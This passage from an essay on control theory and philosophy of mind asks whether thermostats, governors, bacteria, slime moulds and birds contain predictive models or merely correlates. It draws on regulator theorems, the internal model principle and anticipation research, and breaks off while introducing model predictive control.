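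Bishop and Nasuto would reply that a computation exists only for an observer, who decides which voltages stand for which symbols. But the boiler will start at the same time however an observer labels the voltages in the thermostat. That time depends on the physical state that stores the warm-up rate, even if nobody is there to interpret it.

The best case for the premise is that a living system has something to lose. Bishop and Nasuto adopt the philosopher Mark Bickhard's view that a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system to maintain itself. A cold room harms the householder who set the temperature, but not the thermostat. This is a good reason to deny that the thermostat has a stake in its forecast, but not to deny that it makes one. If it predicts 20 °C at seven and the room is then at 18 °C, the prediction is false, whether or not the error matters to the thermostat.

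## When a controller contains a model and not just a correlate

Many older thermostats cannot make a false forecast because no part of them forecasts. They contain a bimetal strip, two bonded metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms and eventually breaks the boiler's circuit. The bend is a correlate of the room's temperature because the two vary together. Several mathematical results seem to show that any device that controls something well must contain a model of it. If they really showed this, the strip would contain a model too, and the foresight criterion's requirement for an internal model would exclude almost nothing.

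### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that good regulation requires a model. If they succeeded, an engineer designing airport traffic control could start by modelling the traffic without fear of wasting effort. A brain that regulates its owner's survival well would also have to model its surroundings.

They considered a system in some state *s*, a regulator that takes an action *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. Regulation is successful, by their definition, when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measured the variation by its entropy,

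*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time, and a building's controller can heat, cool or do neither. If it never does anything, three indoor temperatures are equally common, and the entropy is 1.58 bits. If it heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and otherwise does nothing, the indoor temperature can stay constant, and the entropy is zero.

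The proof starts with a regulator that has already reached the lowest possible outcome entropy but sometimes takes different actions in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability between two such actions, in one direction or the other, would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so all the actions the regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state.

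For Conant and Ashby, a regulator that follows such a rule is a model of the system. In the example, the rule is just a list: heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot, and do neither when it is mild. The card of starting times for the heating would count as a model too.

Even in this weak sense, the theorem does not cover every good regulator. If opening an inner door makes no difference in mild weather, a controller that then decides by coin toss whether to open it regulates just as well, but the weather does not determine its actions. Conant and Ashby dismissed such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the more serious objection that the rule could assign the same action to every state. Someone who kept an engine's steam valve shut would hold its speed at zero under any load. The entropy of the speed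 would be zero, so this person would be an optimal regulator and, by the theorem's standard, a model of the engine.

The 1970 paper describes one case that resembles anticipation. A cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by producing more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the animal, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of regulation superior, since a regulator that acts only after an error can never remove all the variation. But their theorem relates the state to the action and involves no later time, so it cannot show that the cow forecasts anything.

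### A controller that copies its disturbance

Control engineers have a stronger result about a narrower class of controllers. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that to keep regulating perfectly when the system's properties change slightly, a controller needs feedback from the regulated quantity and a model of the rule that generates the outside signals it has to deal with.

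The simplest such signal is a constant disturbance. Suppose a draught cools a room by 2 °C at every step. Let *y*(*t*) be the room's temperature relative to the target, so that it is negative when the room is too cold, and let *u*(*t*) be the warming that the controller supplies:

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) − 2

A controller that responds only to the present error, with *u*(*t*) = −*y*(*t*), leaves the room 2 °C too cold forever. It must supply 2 °C of warming at every step to balance the draught, but it supplies that much only while the error is 2 °C.

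The solution is to add a running total of past errors, which engineers call an integrator. If *z*(*t*) is the total,

*u*(*t*) = −*y*(*t*) + *z*(*t*), and *z*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t*) − *y*(*t*)/4

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room relative to target, *y* | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Integrator, *z* | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

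The integrator settles at 2, the amount needed to cancel the draught, although nobody gave the controller that number. Once the error has gone, the integrator keeps its value, so *z*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t*). The draught is constant, so it follows the same rule, and in this sense the controller contains a model of it. In practical terms, according to the trade magazine Machine Design, the controller must be able to generate the signal itself, without further input.

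*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) derives a more general version for systems with a finite number of states. While regulation is perfect, the controller has no error to respond to, so it runs on its own. Under Wonham's assumptions, its states must then follow one another just as the states of the outside system do.

A single integrator can copy only a constant disturbance. If the draught grew stronger by 0.1 °C at every step, the integrator's output would have to grow at the same rate, but it grows only when there is an error, so the room would settle 0.4 °C below the target. Adding a second integrator can remove this error because the two together can copy steady growth. The controller must also be stable, however. In an example from Purdue University, simply adding a second integrator made the error grow without limit.

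The requirement that regulation survive small changes also matters. An engineer who had measured the draught could keep the room just as warm without an integrator by making the controller always supply an extra 2 °C. This would fail as soon as someone opened the window a little wider.

An integrator is a better candidate for a model than the bend of a bimetal strip, but it does not look ahead. Its value depends on past errors and corresponds to the current draught. If someone shuts the window, the integrator is still at 2, so the room becomes 2 °C too warm at the next step, even if the window shuts at the same time every evening.

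A controller needs an internal oscillator to perfectly cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave. An engineer could predict the disturbance by running a copy of that oscillator faster than real time, but the controller's own oscillator only keeps pace with the disturbance. So a controller can contain a model in Craik's sense and still lack foresight.

Wonham compares internal models to a lesson Mark Twain received from a Mississippi river pilot, who told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head instead of the one before his eyes. The comparison overstates what an integrator can do, since a pilot who knows the river can begin to turn before reaching a bend. Wonham concedes that the internal model principle captures only a primitive intelligence and leaves out learning and problem-solving.

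### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers every good regulator, including an organism that regulates its own body temperature. It does so by changing what it means to have a model.

An observer decides which combinations of the agent's state and the environment's state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. The observer can then treat each of the agent's states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

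A thermostat might switch the heat off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 18 °C. If the room warms or cools by one degree at each step, the heat is on at 18, 19 and 20 °C on the way up, and off at 21, 20 and 19 °C on the way down. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 19, 20 or 21 °C.

These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 18, 19 or 20 °C and knew the heat was on would expect 19, 20 or 21 °C next. If the thermostat then stayed on, they would conclude that the room was at 19 or 20 °C, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "on". If it switched off, they would conclude that the room was at 21 °C, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "off". These conclusions are more precise than the assigned beliefs, but the definition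 allows an agent to forget. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent has such an interpretation if and only if it regulates well.

The thermostat does none of this reasoning. It has a switch with two positions, and the observer works out what follows from each belief. Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer could assign different beliefs to the same device.

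They also apply the theorem to a doorstop, which does its job without ever changing state and so has a single, permanent belief that the door is where it should be. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. They call the doorstop's model trivial and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one, we cannot use the theorem to distinguish a controller that contains a model from one that merely contains a useful correlate.

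### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues considered agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The probability of moving to any given state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its policy deterministically chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

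A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any policy could achieve, so *δ* = 0 describes a perfect agent and a larger *δ* allows worse performance.

The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 35% of pushes. It succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than *k* times. Its first press shows which result it treats as more likely.

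| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Red |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Red |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Green |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Green |

A perfect agent changes from red to green at *k* = 7, and dividing 7 by 20 gives 0.35. Someone who knew nothing about the door could learn how stiff it is by watching which button the robot presses. A less reliable agent gives a less exact estimate. With *δ* = 0.4, the robot could press either button when *k* is 6 or 7, so the change could come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

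If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the general guarantee is

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

A goal of 20 pushes has 41 sub-goals, because the robot has to press a button once and then, 20 times, go to the door and get a particular result. For a perfect agent, the formula gives an error of at most 0.11 with 20 pushes and at most 0.011 with 2,000. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have policies that contain more accurate information about the world.

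The theorem does not apply to an agent that must achieve every goal with its next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, the agent should push, whether pushing works 35% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that watching this kind of agent cannot put any useful limit on the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to a simple thermostat, which has one goal and responds only to the present error.

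In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) deals with uneven ability by giving a separate guarantee for each transition between states. A robot that is good with doors but bad with stairs would reveal an accurate model of doors only.

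*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their surroundings. The extended proof requires *δ* to be below one half, because an agent that always chose between the two buttons by coin toss would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work, such as a choice between one opening and several failures in a row. Suppose the robot would rather try for one opening than three failures, but would rather try for two failures than one opening. Then *p* is at least (1 − *p*)³ and at most (1 − *p*)². These two choices therefore put *p* between 0.32 and 0.38, which nearly determines how stiff the door is.

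Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension, which is that an optimal agent still reveals the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Only its first action has to depend on knowledge of the world. After that it can move at random, since there is no time limit, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

### A model that nothing uses

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The heating card shows the difference. If the card gives a starting time of 4:00 for a room at 14 °C and 5:00 for a room at 16 °C, anyone can work out that the room takes half an hour to warm by one degree. The card encodes this rate without stating it, and someone who follows the card never calculates it.

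A larger card could meet the requirements of the proof. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With about 20 either-or questions for each probability, a list of 40,000 first moves and directions for getting from any state to any other would be enough. A small computer could store all this. An investigator could extract an accurate model from the list, although the agent would only look up its next move.

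The best argument against this is that such an agent is not really general. It can handle only the goals on its list, and the number of possible goals grows so quickly with *n* that no computer could list them all. An agent that handles unfamiliar goals must work out its actions from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect very capable agents to use models, but it depends on storage limits that the theorem leaves out, since the proof needs only a small set of goals. To find out whether a particular trained network plans with a model, researchers still have to look inside it.

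### Five tests

Five tests can help to decide whether a controller contains a model. A useful pair of cases is the bimetal strip and the governor that James Watt built to keep steam engines at a constant speed. In Watt's device, the engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. The arms rise as the spindle speeds up, and a linkage then partly closes the steam valve. If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns steadily at *ω* radians per second, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle satisfies

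cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 cm long hang at 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, at 53° for 70 turns, and at 62° for 80.

The table lists the tests roughly from the weakest to the strongest, with the forecasting thermostat for comparison.

| Test | Bimetal strip | Watt governor | Forecasting thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: an inner state varies with something outside | Bend varies with room temperature | Arm angle varies with engine speed | Reading varies with room temperature |
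| Matching structure: relations among inner states match relations outside | A warmer room means more bend | A faster engine means higher arms | More degrees to go means a longer warm-up |
| Use: the system acts on the inner state | Strip breaks the circuit | Arms move the valve | Result sets the starting time |
| Hypothetical cases: the inner process can work out what would follow from a situation that is not actual | No | No | Yes, for any room temperature |
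| Alteration: changing the inner state changes behaviour in the right way | Pressing the strip stops the boiler | Lifting the arms closes the valve | Storing a slower warm-up rate makes the heating start earlier |

Correlation is too common to be enough for representation, and a representation can exist without it. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector that has only given false alarms. Its alarm has never varied with radiation, but it still represents a leak because its makers and users rely on it to signal one.

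The strip and the governor only partly match the world's structure. Their states are in the right order, but nothing in them corresponds to how the world changes by itself. The strip, for example, has no counterpart to the rate at which the boiler warms the room. An integrator matches more of the structure because it follows the same rule as the draught.

The requirement that a controller use its model excludes a forecast that it displays but does not act on. In Bechtel's account, a representation needs a user, which is another part of the system that responds to the representation because of the information it carries. In the boiler, the circuit is the part that uses the strip.

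Models differ most clearly from correlates in that they can handle hypothetical cases. Warming the strip with a match shows how the thermostat would respond to a warmer room, but not how the room would respond to the boiler. On a mild afternoon, the forecasting thermostat can take a hypothetical temperature of 14 °C and calculate that the room would need three hours to reach 20 °C. A forward model can also compare the results of different actions.

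Altering an inner state gives the best evidence that a system uses it. The thermostat's strip passes this test, since pressing it has the same effect as a warm room. This shows that the thermostat relies on the strip as a sign of the present temperature, but not that the strip is a model of anything. To find foresight, an experimenter has to alter the forecast, for example by storing a slower warm-up rate in the forecasting thermostat. The process that uses this rate also handles hypothetical cases, so in this case the two strongest tests together identify a model that the system uses to look ahead.

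Richens and colleagues warn that the alteration test risks circular reasoning. They argue that anyone who assumes an agent will respond correctly when its inner model is changed has already assumed that the agent has a causal model of the world. This is a fair objection to making that assumption in a proof, but an experimenter does not have to assume the result, because altering the supposed model might have no effect.

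### Does the governor represent anything?

In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that minds might work without internal representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the engine's speed, compares this with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device keeps the engine steady without any of these separate steps. Van Gelder concluded that equations for how the arms and the engine influence each other explain the governor better than talk of representations does.

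Bechtel answers four of van Gelder's arguments. One is that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word, because they already explain the device by describing how the arms rise when the engine speeds up and how this closes the valve. The flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to register the speed in a form that could.

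Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he requires that something use the correlate, and the valve does.

Van Gelder also denied that the arm angle correlates with the engine's speed. When the speed changes, the arms take time to catch up, and they move the valve in the meantime. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or partly wrong and still represent. That seems right, since a slow thermometer still measures the temperature. But because the arms lag behind the engine's speed, they are far from forecasting it.

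Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the governor's arms and the engine constantly determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as representation. Bechtel sees no conflict, because something can stand for a quantity and also help to change it. The forecasting thermostat supports his view, since its forecast that the room needs two hours of heating is about the room even though it also leads the thermostat to heat it.

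Bechtel's case that the governor's arms represent the engine's present speed is stronger than van Gelder's case that they don't. But representing the present speed does not give the governor a predictive model. Van Gelder was right that it has no separate process that calculates what the engine will do, and the equations for the whole device describe its behaviour without one.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory in which organisms act to make their sensations match their predictions. Since even the governor fits this description, fitting it is poor evidence that a system forecasts anything.

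Bechtel also mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's proposal that some tasks, such as long-range planning, require richer representations because they concern things that are not present. The governor's arms register the engine's speed because the engine turns them, but a future load cannot yet affect them. An engine driver who knows that a heavy load is due in a minute can open the valve now, while the governor opens it only after the engine slows down.

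## Anticipation with and without an explicit forecast

If an engine took on a heavy load at noon every day, a clockwork device could open the steam valve a minute early and keep the engine's speed as steady as a driver who knew about the load could. The clockwork shows implicit anticipation, which is behaviour suited to a coming event without any inner state that forecasts it. The driver shows explicit anticipation, which depends on an inner forecast of a later state. Only explicit anticipation meets the foresight criterion, but the two can be very hard to tell apart in a living organism.

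### Four kinds of anticipation

Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, attribute implicit anticipation to reactive control programs so well designed that the system appears to know what is coming. They divide explicit anticipation into three kinds, according to what the system predicts and how it uses the prediction.

| Kind | What the system predicts | Example |
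|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Nothing | A tree sheds its leaves as the days shorten |
| Payoff | How much reward each action will bring | A rat presses whichever lever has paid best |
| Sensory | What it is about to sense, which helps it perceive | A dragonfly's neurons become more sensitive just ahead of a moving target |
| State | A later situation, which helps it choose an action | A motorist pictures a traffic jam and takes another road |

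State anticipation can take a little computation or a lot. A motorist with five junctions ahead can predict only where the usual route leads, which takes five steps, and change plans if the result looks bad. If each junction offers three roads, comparing every possible route means considering 243.

Payoff anticipation is a borderline case. The rat's brain might store the number 8 for one lever and 5 for another, and each number carries some information about the future payoff. But the numbers don't indicate whether pellets or sugar water will arrive, so the rat cannot use them to work out anything beyond the payoff.

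### Bacteria that prepare for the next sugar

In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) compared how lactose switches on maltose genes in *E. coli* to the training of Pavlov's dogs, with evolution in place of learning. Lactose only partly prepares the cell for maltose. Mitchell's thesis on the same work, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), reports that lactose raised the activity of five groups of maltose genes by an average of about 37% of the highest level observed.

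The simplest explanation is that the control systems for two similar sugars interfere with each other by an accident of chemistry. Mitchell tested this by growing bacteria on one sugar for three hours and then moving them to another. After two and a half hours on the second sugar, their numbers were compared with those of bacteria that had not had the first. Bacteria grown first on lactose had a small but significant advantage on maltose. Growing them first on maltose gave no advantage on lactose, and neither galactose nor sucrose could replace lactose as the first sugar.

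The thesis also examined three lines of bacteria that had lived for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose. In all three, lactose now had a much weaker effect on the maltose genes, although the bacteria could still grow on maltose. This suggests that the early response burdens the bacteria and survives in nature because maltose usually follows lactose.

Mitchell's mathematical model shows when such a response pays. Let *p* be the probability that maltose follows lactose, *B* the benefit of being ready, *c* the cost per hour of making the enzymes early, *d* the head start in hours, and *s* the number of hours for which lactose is present. The average advantage of preparing is

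*p*(*B* − *cd*) − (1 − *p*)*cs*

If *B* is 6, *c* is 1, and *d* and *s* are both 3, this comes to 6*p* − 3, so preparing is beneficial only if maltose follows more than half the time. Bacteria don't have to estimate *p*, because lineages that respond too often or not often enough leave fewer descendants.

Later work supports the idea less clearly. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) measured gene activity with seven nutrients whose concentrations change along the intestine, and found the expected anticipatory pattern in 67% of cases. Galactose was an exception. Its concentration also peaks before that of maltose, yet it suppresses the maltose genes. Mutants in which galactose switched these genes on were 12% to 20% less fit than ordinary bacteria, which the researchers attributed to the resources used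 to make the enzymes. But they had produced the mutants by damaging DNA at random, and two of the three had changes in *crp*, which regulates many other genes, so some of the loss may have had other causes. They also call the suppression a negative anticipatory response, but if switching genes on and switching them off both count as anticipation, it is hard to see what result would count against the idea.

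Even if evolution did select the lactose response, the bacteria anticipate maltose only implicitly. Lactose activates the maltose genes, but nothing in the known mechanism represents the later arrival of maltose. An individual cell also cannot learn a new sequence of events. Mitchell exposed bacteria to maltose and then heat every day for three months, and they became more resistant to heat but did not begin to prepare for it in response to maltose.

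### Slime moulds that keep time

The slime mould *Physarum* seems to learn a sequence within its lifetime. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues exposed the mould to three pulses of unfavourable conditions at constant intervals, and it slowed down each time. They report that when they then kept conditions favourable, it slowed spontaneously at the time the next pulse would have come. The pulses were cold and dry, and came every 30 to 90 minutes, according to *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009).

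According to BioEd Online, the same research group suggested that the mould may contain many chemical oscillators that run at different speeds. If pulses arrive at 0, 60 and 120 minutes, oscillators with a period near 60 minutes synchronise with the pulses and with each other, so their effects add up again at 180 minutes. They then drift out of sync and the rhythm fades, but a single later pulse can restore it, as it did in the experiment. Like the oscillator in a controller that cancels a regular disturbance, these oscillators run at the same pace as the pulses, not faster.

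*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on another single-celled organism. The researchers shone blue light on 21 amoebae four times, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between flashes, and then left them in the dark. When the fifth flash was due, the median speed of the fluid inside the cells fell from 23 to 16 micrometres per second, and 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20%. The 20% measure is generous because it compares a cell's slowest few seconds with its typical speed beforehand. In two periods before the first flash, five and eight cells also passed it. Nineteen is still far more than eight, though the researchers could not measure the speeds blind. *Amoeba proteus* lacks *Physarum*'s rhythmic contractions, so it is unclear whether oscillators explain its timing too.

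### Jays and ravens

Experiments on birds provide better candidates for explicit anticipation. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues alternated the room in which they shut western scrub-jays each morning, and only ever provided breakfast in one of the two rooms. When the birds unexpectedly could store pine nuts in either room one evening, they put about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

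The jays might have stored food where they remembered being hungry. In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but one always offered peanuts and the other dog kibble. The birds tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it, which hunger cannot explain. But they might have been following a simpler rule than planning, storing each food wherever they had found little of it before. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues designed a test with Eurasian jays to distinguish this rule from planning. The birds spread their food evenly, which neither explanation predicted.

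Ravens do not store tools in the wild, so if they plan to use one, an inherited habit is less likely to be the explanation. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone and to trade a token for food. They then offered the ravens the stone or the token among useless objects, before the birds could use it. The ravens usually chose the stone or token, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it.

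Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that the stone and the token had brought food throughout training. The ravens might therefore have picked the object with the best record of bringing food, which is payoff anticipation at most. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulation of associative learning could reproduce the main results without planning. Kabadayi and Osvath had found that ravens would pass up a small treat for the tool, but the ravens could have done this because they had learned to value the tool highly.

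In a better test, the right object depends on the task ahead. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows a baited device, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device and ignored tools that had been useful before. A preference for one tool cannot explain this, although a learned link between each device and its tool might.

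### Weak and strong anticipation

Some researchers reject the assumption that sophisticated anticipation needs a forecast. Daniel Dubois called anticipation weak when a system uses a model to predict later states, and strong when the later states come from the system itself. Makarenko (2018), in *Multivaluedness Aspects in Self-organization, Complexity and Computations Investigations by Strong Anticipation*, quotes the definitions. With only one later state, weak anticipation has the same form as the equation Chrisley discusses, in which the next state depends partly on a prediction of it. Strong anticipation puts the next state itself in place of the prediction:

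*x*(*t* + 1) = *A*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* + 1))

The strong version seems to make a state depend on itself before it exists, but often this is just an equation to solve. If *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + 10 − *x*(*t* + 1), then *x*(*t* + 1) = (*x*(*t*) + 10)/2, which depends only on the present. Other cases have several solutions. One of Makarenko's equations is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *λx*(*t*)(1 − *x*(*t*)) − *αx*(*t* + 1)²

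With *λ* = 4, *α* = 2 and *x*(*t*) = 0.5, the next state could be 0.5 or −1. Makarenko finds this ambiguity promising, but a real system would need something else to determine which state comes next.

In *On strong anticipation*, Stepp and Turvey (2009) call anticipation strong when it relies on lawful connections between an organism and its surroundings instead of a model. For them, a fielder who moves so that the ball's image does not accelerate anticipates strongly, as would a pursuer who keeps a constant bearing. Leydesdorff (2011), in *Hyperincursive Cogitata and Incursive Cogitantes*, instead applies "strongly anticipatory" to systems that do use models of themselves.

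Their main argument is that anticipation is too common to depend on models. Body temperature and the hormone cortisol begin to rise before people wake, on different schedules, and organs and cells have schedules of their own. Giving each a model would require an enormous amount of stored knowledge. In movement, a model of a limb would also have to account for unexpected pushes and unfamiliar loads, and modelling only the muscles would leave out the delays at every level below them.

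### A follower that runs ahead

Stepp and Turvey's best example is anticipating synchronisation, in which one system drives another and the driven system ends up ahead. If *x* is the driver and *y* the driven system,

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *τ*))

The last term compares the driver's present state with the driven system's state a time *τ* ago, and pushes *y* to make them equal. Once they are equal, *y*(*t* − *τ*) = *x*(*t*), or equivalently *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + *τ*). The term then vanishes, and since both systems obey the same law *f*, *y* stays ahead of *x* by *τ*.

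Two people walking along a road can do the same. The leader walks one metre per step of time. The follower also walks one metre, plus a quarter of the difference between the leader's present position and the follower's own position two steps earlier:

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + 1 + ¼(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 2))

If they start out side by side, the follower's lead develops as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
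|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres ahead of the leader | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.01 |

The follower settles two metres ahead, where the leader will be in two steps. The delay that made feedback control difficult now produces this lead, but it can still make the follower unstable. If the follower corrected by the whole difference instead of a quarter of it, its swings would keep growing, as the delayed controller's did. Longer delays have the same effect, because a correction made now has less to do with the old state it is meant to correct.

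Physicists have produced the effect with a pair of lasers whose brightness varies chaotically. The transmitting laser responds to its own light after a delay, while the receiving laser gets the same light almost immediately. The receiver therefore goes through the same changes in brightness before the transmitter does. In similar circuits for neurons, a driven neuron fires before the one that drives it.

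At least in the walking example, the follower's own pace partly serves as a model of the leader, because the follower's rule includes walking one metre per step, exactly as the leader does. Without that built-in pace, the same correction would leave the follower two metres behind, and with a pace of 0.8 metres per step it would lead by only 1.2 metres. Stepp and Turvey reply that the two systems need not match, since a simple oscillator can run ahead of a chaotic one in their simulations, but they acknowledge that any mismatch makes the anticipation less reliable.

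The follower's position also corresponds to one the leader will reach later, as a predictive model's state must. If a third person watched the follower to decide which gate to open for the leader, the arrangement would meet the foresight criterion. Anticipating synchronisation can therefore be a way to build a predictive model as well as an alternative to one. Without such an observer, the follower's state is just its behaviour, and no other part of the system uses it as a forecast.

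### Telling them apart

New situations can test whether a system uses an explicit forecast. A planner can combine facts it learned separately, but a bacterium that meets galactose before maltose cannot work out that it should prepare for maltose. The old response must also be unsuited to the goal in the new situation, because the walking follower would move ahead of even an unfamiliar leader who kept the same pace.

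Experimenters can arrange this by making a goal lose its value. In the 1980s Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform one action for pellets and another for sugar water. They then paired one food with illness to make it unpleasant, and tested the rats without giving them any food, so they could not learn from new results. The rats performed an action less often if it had earned the food that was later paired with illness.

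A rat that had stored only the payoffs 8 and 5 would have kept choosing the first action, because neither number had changed, while a rat that predicted pellets and now disliked them would have switched. In *Anticipations control behavior*, Butz and Hoffmann (2002) simulated several of these experiments with a program that learned the results of its actions. They concluded that learning from stored payoffs alone could not reproduce the rats' behaviour.

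Passing this test shows that the animal used a prediction at some point, but perhaps not when it acted. Between the illness and the test, its brain might have replayed earlier experiences and lowered the action's stored value, as Sutton's Dyna program can. Butz and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an animal ran such a simulation earlier or planned when it acted. Testing immediately after the outcome's value changes leaves less time for replay.

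An error that looks like a mistaken forecast may not come from one. The slime mould slows for a pulse that never comes, but it may have only oscillators. If the leader in the walking example stops suddenly, the follower overshoots to about 4.5 metres ahead before settling at 4. Stepp and Turvey report that their simulated systems also make large errors when the driver changes abruptly, and they compare this to surprise. A mistaken forecast is easier to recognise when it affects several goals at once. Someone who wrongly believes that a bridge is open will choose bad routes to every town across the river, and telling them it is closed will correct all the routes.

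### Kind or degree

The case for a difference in kind is that an explicit forecast separates predicting what will happen from deciding what to do about it. If an animal may be in any of ten places and may want any of five foods, it needs 50 fixed responses, one for each combination. An animal that can predict what each place will offer needs only ten predictions and a way to compare them with what it currently wants. If one place changes, it has to revise only one prediction. No amount of fine-tuning the lactose response would give a bacterium this ability.

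Riegler (2003), by contrast, argues in *Whose anticipations?* that implicit anticipation underlies every other form. Even a forecast comes from processes that react to present conditions, with no conscious decision-maker directing them. Stepp and Turvey also point out that a model reacts to present conditions like anything else. Some cases are intermediate. A stored payoff predicts a reward but not the event that brings it, and the walking follower has a state that matches the future but cannot try out alternatives.

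Riegler's argument explains how explicit anticipation could have evolved, but it does not make the two kinds the same, since something can be built entirely from parts of a different kind. Whether a particular act depends on a forecast usually has a definite answer, and an experimenter can look for it by changing the forecast while keeping the cue the same. Forecasts differ in degree in how much they specify, how far ahead they reach and how many decisions can draw on them. A raven that picks up a stone because stones have brought rewards before may behave identically for 17 hours to one that picks it up because it expects the box to return. The two would behave differently if they learned in the meantime that the box was coming back empty.

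## Model predictive control as a test of the criterion

In model predictive control, engineers write the forecast into the program, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour, as researchers must with ravens. Unlike the forecasting thermostat, the method can also try out several courses of action on a model and pick the best, as Craik thought brains did. By the foresight criterion, a heating system that works this way has foresight, which many people will find hard to accept.

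### How the controller chooses

A model predictive controller repeats the same steps at regular intervals, perhaps once an hour. It measures the present state of the plant, then uses a forward model to predict the results of different sequences of actions over a fixed period ahead, called the horizon. It chooses the sequence that best meets its objective while staying within limits, such as a heater's maximum power, but carries out only the first action. At the next interval it measures again and makes a new plan.

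For a heated room, let *x*(*t*) be the temperature now, *p*(*k*) the predicted temperature *k* steps ahead, *u*(*k*) the planned heating at that step, and *d*(*k*) the weather forecast for it. If the horizon is *N* steps long and each step has a cost *c*, the controller chooses *u*(0), *u*(1), …, *u*(*N* − 1) to minimise

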